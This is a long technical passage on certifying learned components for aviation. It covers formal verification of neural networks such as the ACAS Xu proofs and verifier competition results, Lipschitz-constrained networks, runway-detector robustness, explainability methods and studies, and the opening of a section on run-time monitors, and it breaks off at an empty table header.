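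To meet the runway camera's target of one failure in 10,000 approaches, conformal prediction would need 9,999 independent approaches for calibration, and the worst of them would set the margin. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual failure rate with a particular set could easily be higher. Being 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches, as many as a test with no failures would need to show the same thing. Andéol and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that conformal prediction alone can reach sufficiently low levels of risk.

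## Robustness and formal proof

Tests and prediction sets depend on collected images, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has recorded. For learned components, most of these proofs concern local robustness, which means that similar inputs get equivalent outputs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define this for a network that assigns labels. If *C*(*x*) is the label for input *x*, the network is *δ*-locally robust at *x* when

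*C*(*x*′) = *C*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for all *i*

Each pixel value in an image may change by up to *δ*, independently of the others. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If each can rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 196,608 variants, which is too many to test.

A network that labels every image "no runway" is perfectly robust, so robustness does not imply accuracy. Local robustness also differs from generalisation, because it concerns only inputs close to an image that engineers already have. Global robustness is much more demanding, because the component must still do its job when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Katz and colleagues use "global" more narrowly. They call a network globally robust if its scores for any two inputs within *δ* of each other differ by at most a set amount. They compare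 scores rather than labels because two inputs on either side of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. They could prove this property only for small networks.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range for each input and a condition on the output. It proves that the condition always holds, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Most verifiers are designed for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative sum with zero.

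Take the two-neuron network that reports an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and suppose that better training data has corrected it:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
distance = a + b
```

The engineers want to prove that the network never reports more than 10 metres when the aircraft is within 10 metres of the line. The verifier calculates the range of possible values at each layer, starting from the input range. Since *x* lies between −10 and 10, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 10, so their sum lies between 0 and 20. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they allow *a* and *b* to be 10 at the same time.

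The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive, *b* is zero, and if *x* is negative, *a* is zero. The distance is at most 10 in both cases, which completes the proof.

The faulty version of the network, in which *b* was max(0, −2*x* − 10), passed tests with full structural coverage. A verifier finds the fault with one split when it checks whether the network always reports at least 1 metre for an aircraft between 4 and 20 metres to the left. The first neuron gives zero throughout that range, so the verifier splits on whether the second is on or off. The second is off when the aircraft is between 4 and 5 metres to the left. The network reports zero at all of those positions, so each one is a counterexample.

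As with structural coverage, the number of cases can double with each neuron that might be on or off. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their method, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. To delay splitting the problem into a neuron's on and off cases, it lets the neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them. It splits on a neuron only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

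Newer tools get tighter bounds by limiting each neuron with straight-line functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the corrected network, *a* never exceeds (*x* + 10)/2 and *b* never exceeds (10 − *x*)/2. Adding these limits cancels the *x* and leaves a limit of exactly 10 without any split.

### From a 2-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu computes how a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft. It uses seven inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The output is "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

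The original design looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and handles one combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation. Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that no number of encounters can rule out faults between the tested points.

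They checked ten properties with Reluplex. The table shows six of them, with the two about an intruder straight ahead combined.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
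| Intruder close and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but they changed their minds about a requirement after the networks had failed it, so an assessor would want to see their reasons.

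These proofs cover whole regions of the input space, so they are much stronger than proofs of local robustness at a few chosen points. They are possible because there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning, so engineers can write "intruder straight ahead" as a range of numbers, which they cannot do for "runway in light rain".

### Where verifiers stand in 2026

Verifiers have improved much since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including those Reluplex had failed to settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex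 had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property in the table above.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. These are some of its results:

| Problem | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
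| Detecting objects | Cut-down YOLO, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising road signs | Networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small images, hard cases | Networks trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The VGG16 result shows that a large number of parameters no longer always rules out formal proof, although in some of those questions only a single pixel could change. The detection result is less impressive than it looks, because the images are tiny and the condition requires only that the network still detects the same object in some box with enough confidence. The condition doesn't compare the box with the object's true position.

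A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool with a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool. Some errors would go undetected. One tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while the next best reported 123. The benchmark's organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably not have been penalised.

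DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool when its output replaces a verification step that nobody then repeats. Qualifying a large, fast-changing verifier would be difficult. It would be easier if the verifier wrote out each proof for a small, separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require this eventually.

Rounding can also weaken a proof, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct answers. PyRAT, from the French institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof must still match the order of operations in the onboard program.

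### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Ten proved properties are not a complete specification, because they leave many situations in which the network could give different advice from the table. The table is the version that experts have studied for years.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes an Airbus-led design that avoids this problem by keeping part of the table. The drone uses the network in regions where a verifier can prove that the network agrees with the table, and uses the stored part of the table everywhere else. For inputs that lie between the table's entries, a reasonable rule is to count the network as agreeing if its advice matches the table's advice at any of the surrounding points.

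This is probably the most convincing use of formal proof for a learned component so far. If a proof fails or takes too long, the designers lose some of the memory saving, but the system's advice stays acceptable. They do not have to understand why the network disagrees with the table, or retrain it until the two agree. The conventional parts, including the code that chooses between network and table, can go through DO-178C as usual.

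The design works only when a complete table already exists. A camera-based system has no such table, so its fallback has to be another sensor, a conventional program or the pilot.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Instead of analysing a network after training, developers can limit how sharply it is able to react, which is the purpose of one of DEEL's software libraries. The Lipschitz constant *L* of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

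‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which can stretch distances by at most a known factor. A ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the layers' factors is an upper limit for *L*. In an ordinary network this limit is usually too high to be useful, since ten layers that can each double distances give a limit of 1,024. DEEL's method constrains every layer during training so that *L* is at most 1.

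A guarantee then follows from the scores. Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin *m*, and the input moves by a distance *r*. The list of scores moves by at most *Lr*. The margin shrinks fastest if the top score falls and its rival rises by equal amounts, which can be at most *Lr*/√2 each. The margin then loses √2 · *Lr*, so the label cannot change as long as

*r* < *m* / (√2 · *L*)

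All the other labels start further behind, so the same radius covers them.

With *L* = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is about 0.99. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size could take one colour of one pixel almost from off to fully on. Spread evenly over the 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 image, the same change would alter each value by 0.0022, or about half of one of the camera's 255 brightness steps.

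The calculation takes one subtraction and one division, so an aircraft could repeat it for every image in flight. A verifier takes seconds or minutes, which is too slow for this. However, the certified radius is often smaller than the true one, because *L* describes the worst case over all inputs.

It is less clear how much accuracy such a network loses. Béthune and colleagues, who worked on DEEL, argued in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that a network with *L* = 1 can separate labels with boundaries as complicated as any other network's. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would raise *L* without moving those boundaries. In practice, though, there is a trade-off in training between getting more examples right and getting them right by a wide margin, and settings in the loss function control it.

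Results from a related method suggest that training networks to be verifiable can reduce their accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to minimise the kind of bounds that verifiers compute. The networks were tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy.

| Allowed change per pixel value | Correct on unchanged images | Provably correct for all allowed changes |
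|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 of 255 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The true figures in the last column may be somewhat higher, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images in the first row and 1.3% in the second. Finding a runway may be easier than telling ten kinds of object apart, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller. But a runway camera that is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 approaches can lose very little accuracy, and a guarantee against invisible changes to the image would not make up for more missed runways.

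### Proving that the box stays on the runway

A runway detector outputs a box, so its robustness can't be defined as the label staying the same. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and ONERA, instead requires the overlap between boxes to stay at or above 0.5 for every allowed change to the image. Overlap is measured as in the LARD 2.0 tests, by dividing shared area by total area.

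The method first uses a standard verifier to calculate how far each of the box's four coordinates could move, then finds the worst overlap within those ranges. The overlap can only get worse as a coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box has every coordinate at one end of its range, and checking the 16 combinations gives the exact answer. Applying the overlap formula to the ranges one operation at a time would give very loose results, because the same coordinate appears in several places and could take a different value in each.

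Small bounding boxes are more sensitive to pixel errors. If a distant runway fills a box of 14 by 5 pixels and each side can move by one pixel, the worst case is a box of 12 by 3, which has an overlap of 36/70, or 0.51, with the original. The same error on a box of 35 by 20 leaves an overlap of 0.85.

The team tested a small network on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. The table shows the share of boxes with a proved overlap of at least 0.5 when the first step uses the tightest bounds.

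| Change to the image | Size | Operation by operation | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The second step is a clear improvement and adds almost no computing time. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is only a fifth of the smallest brightness difference an ordinary 8-bit camera can record. The brightness shifts are more realistic, at one or two times that difference, but still far smaller than the effect of a passing cloud. Cohen and colleagues call the network a toy model. They found that it was least stable far from the runway, where a brightness shift of only 0.002 lowered the guaranteed overlap in one image to 0.34.

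The second stage of the landing system, which finds key points of the runway inside the box, is weaker still. In other researchers' work on this stage, every image passed only with noise of up to 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the box. Cohen and colleagues combine the two stages by taking the smaller figure, a method they describe as naive. It ignores that moving the box also changes the cropped image that the second stage receives.

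A high overlap may not be what the second stage needs. A box that matches the true one but is missing the bottom tenth has an overlap of 0.9, yet it could cut off both of the runway's near corners. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The paper therefore requires the box to contain the whole runway as well as overlap it closely. A verifier could easily check containment, since it only has to compare the worst value of each coordinate with the true one.

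### Fog, glare and new airports

Durand and colleagues object that the conditions a pilot would worry about, such as fog, low sun and unfamiliar runways, do not resemble a tiny change to each pixel. They add that formal verifiers are too slow and too restricted for real aerospace networks, and they prefer to treat the detector as a black box. Their statistical method samples landing conditions in a simulator, concentrates on those where failures seem likely, and estimates an overall failure probability. The method addresses the conditions that matter, but it produces an estimate rather than a proof, and that estimate depends on how faithful the simulator is.

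The complaint about speed has become less valid since 2023, as the VGG16 result shows. It still applies to detectors, because those that verifiers have handled are much smaller than the ones a manufacturer would want to fly.

To address fog and glare, engineers can attach a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers, then have the verifier vary those numbers instead of the pixels. In the 2026 competition, one such generator produced the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions about it, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Several tools also settled all 60 questions about a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using generated camera images.

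This is a real advance, because a proof over "every distance from 20 to 25 metres" would be meaningful to a safety engineer. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and synthetic training images have the same weakness. The ranges can also be very small. In one set of questions about camera movement, the best tools settled 99 out of 100, but the questions allowed shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

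Local robustness remains useful as a minimum standard, which is how Cohen and colleagues present it. An assessor seems to have little reason to accept a detector that loses the runway when the image brightens by one step. Counterexamples are also valuable because each one is a specific failure that developers can examine. Cohen and colleagues suggest also using their overlap calculation during training, so that the detector learns to keep its boxes stable.

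These proofs do not cover new airports. A guarantee for pixel changes to 40 images from Reykjavík does not extend to a runway in Bergen, however many changes it includes. Developers could measure how often a detector is provably robust on images from many airports, but that share would be an estimate from a sample. They would need as many independent landing approaches to establish it as they would for an ordinary error rate.

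## Explainability and whether certification needs it

Test scores and proofs show how a detector behaves on particular images, but not which features of those images it relies on. If engineers knew that it relied on the white stripes at the start of a runway, they could predict that it might fail when snow covers them, even without any images of snow. Explainability is the extent to which people can get reliable and relevant information about how a model produces its results. EASA's definition adds that the information must be understandable, suitably detailed and timely.

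Researchers use "interpretability" in several senses, and Cima and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish it from explainability. Delseny and colleagues call an explanation interpretable when recipients can connect it with what they already know. They also want explanations to be complete, meaning precise enough for the recipient's purpose and clear about the conditions in which they hold. An "interpretable model", however, usually means a model simple enough for people to follow without a separate explanation.

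Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect and follow how a model works. Anyone with the weights of a frozen network can inspect all of it and could repeat its calculations by hand, but going through millions of multiplications would not tell an engineer why the network missed a runway.

Tracing a design to its requirements shows why each part exists, but a pilot can still be confused by what a fully traced autopilot does. An engineer may also explain one of a network's errors convincingly without being able to trace any of its weights to a requirement. Explanations therefore do not restore the link between requirements and design that training breaks.

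### Who needs an explanation, and for what

EASA divides explainability into two kinds by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system at work.

| Audience | What they must be able to do with an explanation |
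|---|---|
| Developers | Find where the model performs badly and why, and correct it |
| Certification authority | Judge whether the model's answers depend on the right things and whether it does anything unintended |
| Accident investigators | Reconstruct what the system received and did, find the cause, and work out where else the failure could occur |
| Pilots and controllers | Anticipate what the system will do, decide whether to accept its answer, and take over if necessary |

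EASA expects applicants to identify these audiences and their expertise, work out what each needs, and document the methods that will provide it. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) also takes account of the audience's expertise, and lists numbers, pictures, text and examples among the possible forms of explanation.

Investigators depend on what the aircraft recorded. EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, in crash-resistant memory if the system is airborne. Because a frozen network's answers are repeatable, investigators could replay the approach and then alter the images to see what would have changed the outcome, which they cannot do with a pilot. But they would need the exact images. Recording 10 uncompressed colour images a second, each 512 by 512 pixels, would take about 28 gigabytes an hour. Compression could change the pixels enough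 to hide the error.

Pilots need much less detail, but they need it quickly. According to Delseny and colleagues, a pilot who has to take over must understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve, and the available actions. Explaining the model's internal logic at that moment could do harm by delaying the pilot's response. A pilot who supervises the system must see at once which parts of the scene led to its decision, and an outline around the runway on the camera image might be enough. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to operations with no human end user present, where only engineers, authorities and investigators would receive explanations.

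### Attribution maps

DEEL's main explainability library, Xplique, collects many of the available techniques. The most common are attribution maps, which colour each part of an image according to how much it contributed to a particular output.

Occlusion is the simplest way to map which parts of an image affect a network's output. The software covers a small rectangle of the image with a plain colour, runs the network again, records how far the score for "runway" falls, and repeats this at each position. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 runs. A related method, LIME, greys out random combinations of larger patches and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights show which patches mattered for that image and close variations of it.

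Gradient methods need access to the network's internals but far fewer runs. They use the same calculus as training, except that they hold the weights fixed and calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. There are several variations:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores.
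- Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network, weights each of that layer's feature maps by its effect on the score, and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map.

A gradient can reveal a fault that a test misses. When the aircraft is 10 metres to the left of the centreline, the faulty two-neuron network that measures this distance gives the right answer and passes the test. But its gradient there is −2, so moving one metre further left raises the reported distance by two metres instead of one. An engineer could find this fault from the gradient because they know what the gradient should be, whereas nobody knows the correct gradient for each pixel in a picture of a runway.

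Occlusion maps can also mislead. If a detector can identify a runway from either its outline or its markings, covering only one leaves the score unchanged. The map then shows neither as important, even though the detector would fail if both were covered.

### Concepts and influential training images

An attribution map shows where the network found its evidence, but not what it found there. A bright patch over the start of the runway could mean that the network responds to the stripes, the colour of the tarmac or the contrast with the grass. Concept methods try to tell these apart. One of them is CRAFT, which is included in Xplique and works roughly as follows:

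1. Collect images that the network labels "runway" and cut them into small crops.
2. Run each crop through the network as far as a late layer and record the outputs of the units there. If they are ReLUs, none of the outputs is negative.
3. Put the outputs in a table *A* with one row per crop, and find two smaller tables without negative entries such that *A* ≈ *U* · *W*. Each row of *W* is a pattern of outputs that recurs across the crops, called a concept. Each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one crop.
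4. Vary the amounts at random and measure how much of the variation in the "runway" score each concept causes.
5. Show an engineer the crops that contain most of each important concept.

If a concept seems to mix several things, the engineer can repeat the analysis at an earlier layer to separate them. A person has to name the patterns the software finds. An engineer who sees crops full of white stripes may write "runway markings" when the network would respond just as strongly to a pedestrian crossing.

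Another approach is to generate an image that maximises a chosen output. Cima and colleagues describe this as a useful check that can expose strange behaviour, such as a manufacturer's logo raising the score for "helicopter". But different settings can produce quite different images, and published examples are usually the ones that make most sense to people.

Influence functions look for the cause in the training data. For each training image, they estimate how the loss on a particular error would change if developers removed that image and trained again. With *n* training images, the change is about

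(1/*n*) · ∇ℓ(error)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(training image)

Here ∇ℓ lists how sensitive the loss on an image is to each weight, and *H* describes how those sensitivities, averaged over the training set, change as the weights change. A large negative result means removing the image would reduce the error, perhaps because its label is wrong. For a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so tools such as DEEL's Influenciae library have to approximate. The formula also assumes that training found a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for large networks. The results are therefore safer to use as a list of images to inspect than as measurements.

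### The traffic cone and the helicopter

A Daedalean network for detecting other aircraft once identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Cima and colleagues give a possible explanation. The training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a roughly cone-shaped part. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* identifies this part as the rotor pylon. If the explanation is right, the network had learned to recognize the R66 by a feature that objects on the ground can also have.

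An ordinary test with a cone in the picture would reveal the false alarm, but the explanation also helps predict where else the network will fail. The network might also give false alarms for tents or pointed roofs, and it might miss helicopters whose rotors stand on a differently shaped part. Testing only with more R66 images would reveal neither problem, because the feature works on all of them.

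So far this is only a plausible explanation. Cima and colleagues present the cone as the kind of error that explainability methods can identify, but they don't say that one of these methods found it. Engineers could test the explanation by covering the pylon in the R66 images and seeing whether the score falls, or by editing in a pylon of another shape. If it is right, an influence function should also rank R66 images among the most influential for the cone. If these checks fail, the resemblance may be a coincidence that appeals to people.

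In another well-known case, an explanation did expose the fault. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using pictures in which the background indicated which animal was shown. When the classifier called a husky a wolf, the explanation map highlighted the snow around the animal. But the researchers had planted this shortcut, so they knew what to look for.

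### Maps that do not depend on the network

A map can look convincing without containing any information about the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised checks for this, which Cima and colleagues summarise. They compared the maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones. They also trained a network on scrambled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They then compared the maps with the output of a simple program that traces edges in a picture.

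If a method produces much the same maps when the network's weights are random, those maps cannot be showing what the network learned. The plain gradient method and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that keeps only positive gradients to get cleaner pictures, failed them. Judging maps by eye can therefore mislead, because an edge-tracing program would also draw the sharp outlines that look like evidence that the network has recognised an object.

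A map that passes the test may still be uninformative. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published two maps for one photograph of a husky, one explaining the label "husky" and the other the label "flute", and they highlight much the same area. A reader who saw only the "husky" map would probably have found it reassuring.

### Do explanations help people predict a network?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, part of DEEL, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's answers. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed screening. Each participant saw 15 training images with the network's answers, in three sessions of five. After each session, participants predicted the network's answers for seven new images. They saw no explanations during these tests, so an explanation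 map could not give the answer away.

Some participants trained with one of six kinds of attribution map and others with none. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the network. There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network relied on the background instead of the animal, as in Ribeiro's experiment. Half the examples were errors, so knowing about dogs did not help.
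- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A standard network often confused the two species, and half the examples were errors.

The table shows each group's accuracy across the three tests, relative to the group without explanations. Bold figures are statistically significant improvements.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
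|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps clearly helped with the huskies. In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for those without explanations. But the wrong rule this network followed was about as simple as possible, and people with the best available map still mispredicted the network's answers about one time in six.

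None of the maps helped with the fox task, which is the most like a certification engineer's because it involves predicting when a generally capable network will fail. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A map can show that the network uses the ears without showing whether it responds to how wide or how pointed they are. A runway and a motorway seen from several kilometres away might pose the same problem, since the map would highlight a long grey strip in both.

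The study also undermines a common way of comparing methods, in which developers measure a map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marks as most important and checking how fast the score falls. Colin and colleagues found that this measure did not predict which maps helped people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Delseny and colleagues had left open how to define a measure of confidence in an explanation, and the deletion test, the most popular candidate, appears not to measure usefulness.

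These participants were not engineers, and they had a few minutes and 15 images. A specialist with several weeks could combine methods and test each suspicion with new images, so the results probably understate how much explanations can help during development. The results are more worrying for the cockpit, where people have even less time.

If the missing information is what the network sees, concept methods should do better, but the evidence is mixed. When Fel and colleagues introduced CRAFT in 2023, they tested it on the same three tasks and reported a significant improvement on two. But Colin and colleagues cite another study that planted known biases in artificial images and found that neither concepts nor altered versions of the images helped people identify the biases.

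### Should authorities reject every opaque component?

A ban on certifying opaque components would rule out too much, although a strict authority could argue that if nobody understands why a component works, nobody can know when it will stop working. The ban would exclude the ACAS Xu networks, despite the proofs about them and the table that can back them up, and even the complex processors that aircraft already carry.

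Cima and colleagues also argue that well-chosen data, a controlled training process and statistical guarantees together explain a network better than anyone can explain complex human decisions. That may be true, but examiners know a great deal about how people go wrong. They can safely assume that a student pilot who recognises helicopters will not report a traffic cone as one. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that people generally cope with situations outside their training.

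It is easier to defend the narrower rule that opacity matters when nobody can check the component's behaviour across its domain in some other way. The runway camera meets this condition. Its manufacturer could try to make the component less opaque, or argue that enough evidence about its behaviour makes an explanation unnecessary.

Rudin favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. A separate explanation of a network simplifies it and must be wrong for some inputs, because otherwise it would be as complicated as the network. Delseny and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently complete causal explanation of a network could replace the network. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are already pushing some applicants back towards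 AI based on explicit knowledge.

The usual objection to simple models is that they perform too badly on images. Cima and colleagues assume this without testing it, but the assumption is reasonable for raw pixels. Networks with some parts that are easier to interpret are a compromise, since the rest of the network remains opaque. In some of these networks, each unit tends to respond to one recognisable part of an object. Others compare the input with stored prototypes that people can inspect.

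For the runway camera, making the opaque part smaller seems more promising. The three-stage design does this by leaving the position calculation to conventional geometry. Its learned stages output the runway corners, and anyone can check whether these are in the right place on the image. A single network that went straight from pixels to position would have no comparable intermediate output for an assessor to check.

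### Judging the behaviour alone

The argument for ignoring explanations is based on the failure rate. The runway camera must complete 30,000 approaches without a miss whether or not anyone understands the network, and maps that explain its outputs do not reduce that number. If the test approaches are representative, it does not matter which features the network uses.

Much then depends on whether the test data are representative. Cima and colleagues discuss a story from machine learning folklore about a tank detector that had learned to tell the time of day, because the pictures with tanks were taken at different hours from those without. They point out that requiring the data to include both tanks and empty scenes at every hour would have prevented this. But that requirement would be written only if somebody had identified the time of day as a condition that matters. Otherwise, test images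 collected in the same way as the training images would contain the same pattern, and the detector would score well on them.

The best reason to use explanations in certification is that a map or a concept may draw attention to a condition that engineers didn't think of when they checked the data set. Cima and colleagues see the methods as a way to look for evidence that the model uses its data in ways that don't match the intended conditions. EASA gives them similar goals, including detecting remaining bias and unintended behaviour, but says that explanations are impractical unless learning assurance first provides confidence in the model.

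A strange explanation is stronger evidence against a model than a sensible one is in its favour. Suppose, for illustration, that saliency maps look sensible for 90% of sound detectors and 60% of unsound ones. A sensible map then raises the odds that a detector is sound by a factor of only 1.5, while a strange map lowers them by a factor of 4. The real figure for unsound detectors is likely to be high too, because a detector that relies on the wrong feature of a runway will still produce a map that highlights the runway.

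### Guarding against misplaced trust

People tend to accept explanations that agree with what they already believe. An engineer who expects the detector to use the runway markings will be satisfied by a map that highlights them, and may not check further. Cima and colleagues warn that explainability methods can create false confidence in this way, and they want precise requirements set in advance.

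The runway camera's specification sorts the features of an approach image by how much they should matter, so it could supply such requirements. Before producing any maps, engineers could write down which images they will use and how much the score may change when they remove the tyre marks or turn the grass brown. This would give them a test that the detector can fail, and the assessor would not have to decide whether a picture looks right. The edited images must still be realistic, or the detector may react to the editing.

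An explanation should not always increase a pilot's trust. EASA notes that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not increase trust in the system, and in that case it should not. The agency also wants the system to report a confidence level for each output, which helps only if that level is accurate. Delseny and colleagues suggest human-in-the-loop trials to assess explanations for operators. Such a trial should include approaches on which the detector is wrong, and count how often pilots accept its answer with and without the explanation. If pilots accept more wrong answers with the explanation, it has made the aircraft less safe, even if they like the display.

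## Run-time monitors, back-up channels and embedded code

A pilot who supervises the runway camera is one safeguard against its errors, and a second program can do part of that job faster. This program, called a run-time monitor, is usually a simple component developed to conventional standards. It checks the learned component during operation and switches to a safe fallback when it detects a problem.

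Suppose the camera gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor catches 99% of these errors. The aircraft then acts on a wrong position about once in a million approaches. Claiming this improvement requires showing that the monitor does catch 99% of the errors, but it doesn't require proving anything about the network's weights.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Durand and colleagues justify the camera's lower assurance level partly by the software that monitors it. An applicant who does the same will probably need evidence of what that software detects.

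### What a monitor needs

The monitor must be able to detect the network's errors. This is hard when the network finds runways in camera images, because if a simple program could do the same, the network would be unnecessary. The monitor therefore has to use other information, such as the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or the runway's known shape.

A monitor must also detect the error in time. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second on a 3° descent is about 16 seconds from its aiming point at a height of 60 metres. A monitor that waits for ten bad images in a row, at ten images a second, takes one of those seconds, during which the aircraft descends almost 4 metres. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, and each second of delay adds 44 metres.

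Finally, the system needs a safe fallback. A train can often brake to a stop and wait, though not safely in a tunnel full of smoke. An aircraft on approach has to go around, which means adding power, climbing away, and then trying again or diverting. It needs enough fuel to do this and, if the camera is at fault, another way of landing. The ACAS Xu hybrid has an unusually good fallback, because its stored table gives acceptable advice wherever the network is not used.

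### Recognising unfamiliar images

Test results apply only to the conditions that the test data represent. Cima and colleagues therefore say that any performance guarantee requires checking the inputs during operation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor and build one of each for a runway detector.

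| Monitor | What it checks | How it works in the experiment | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
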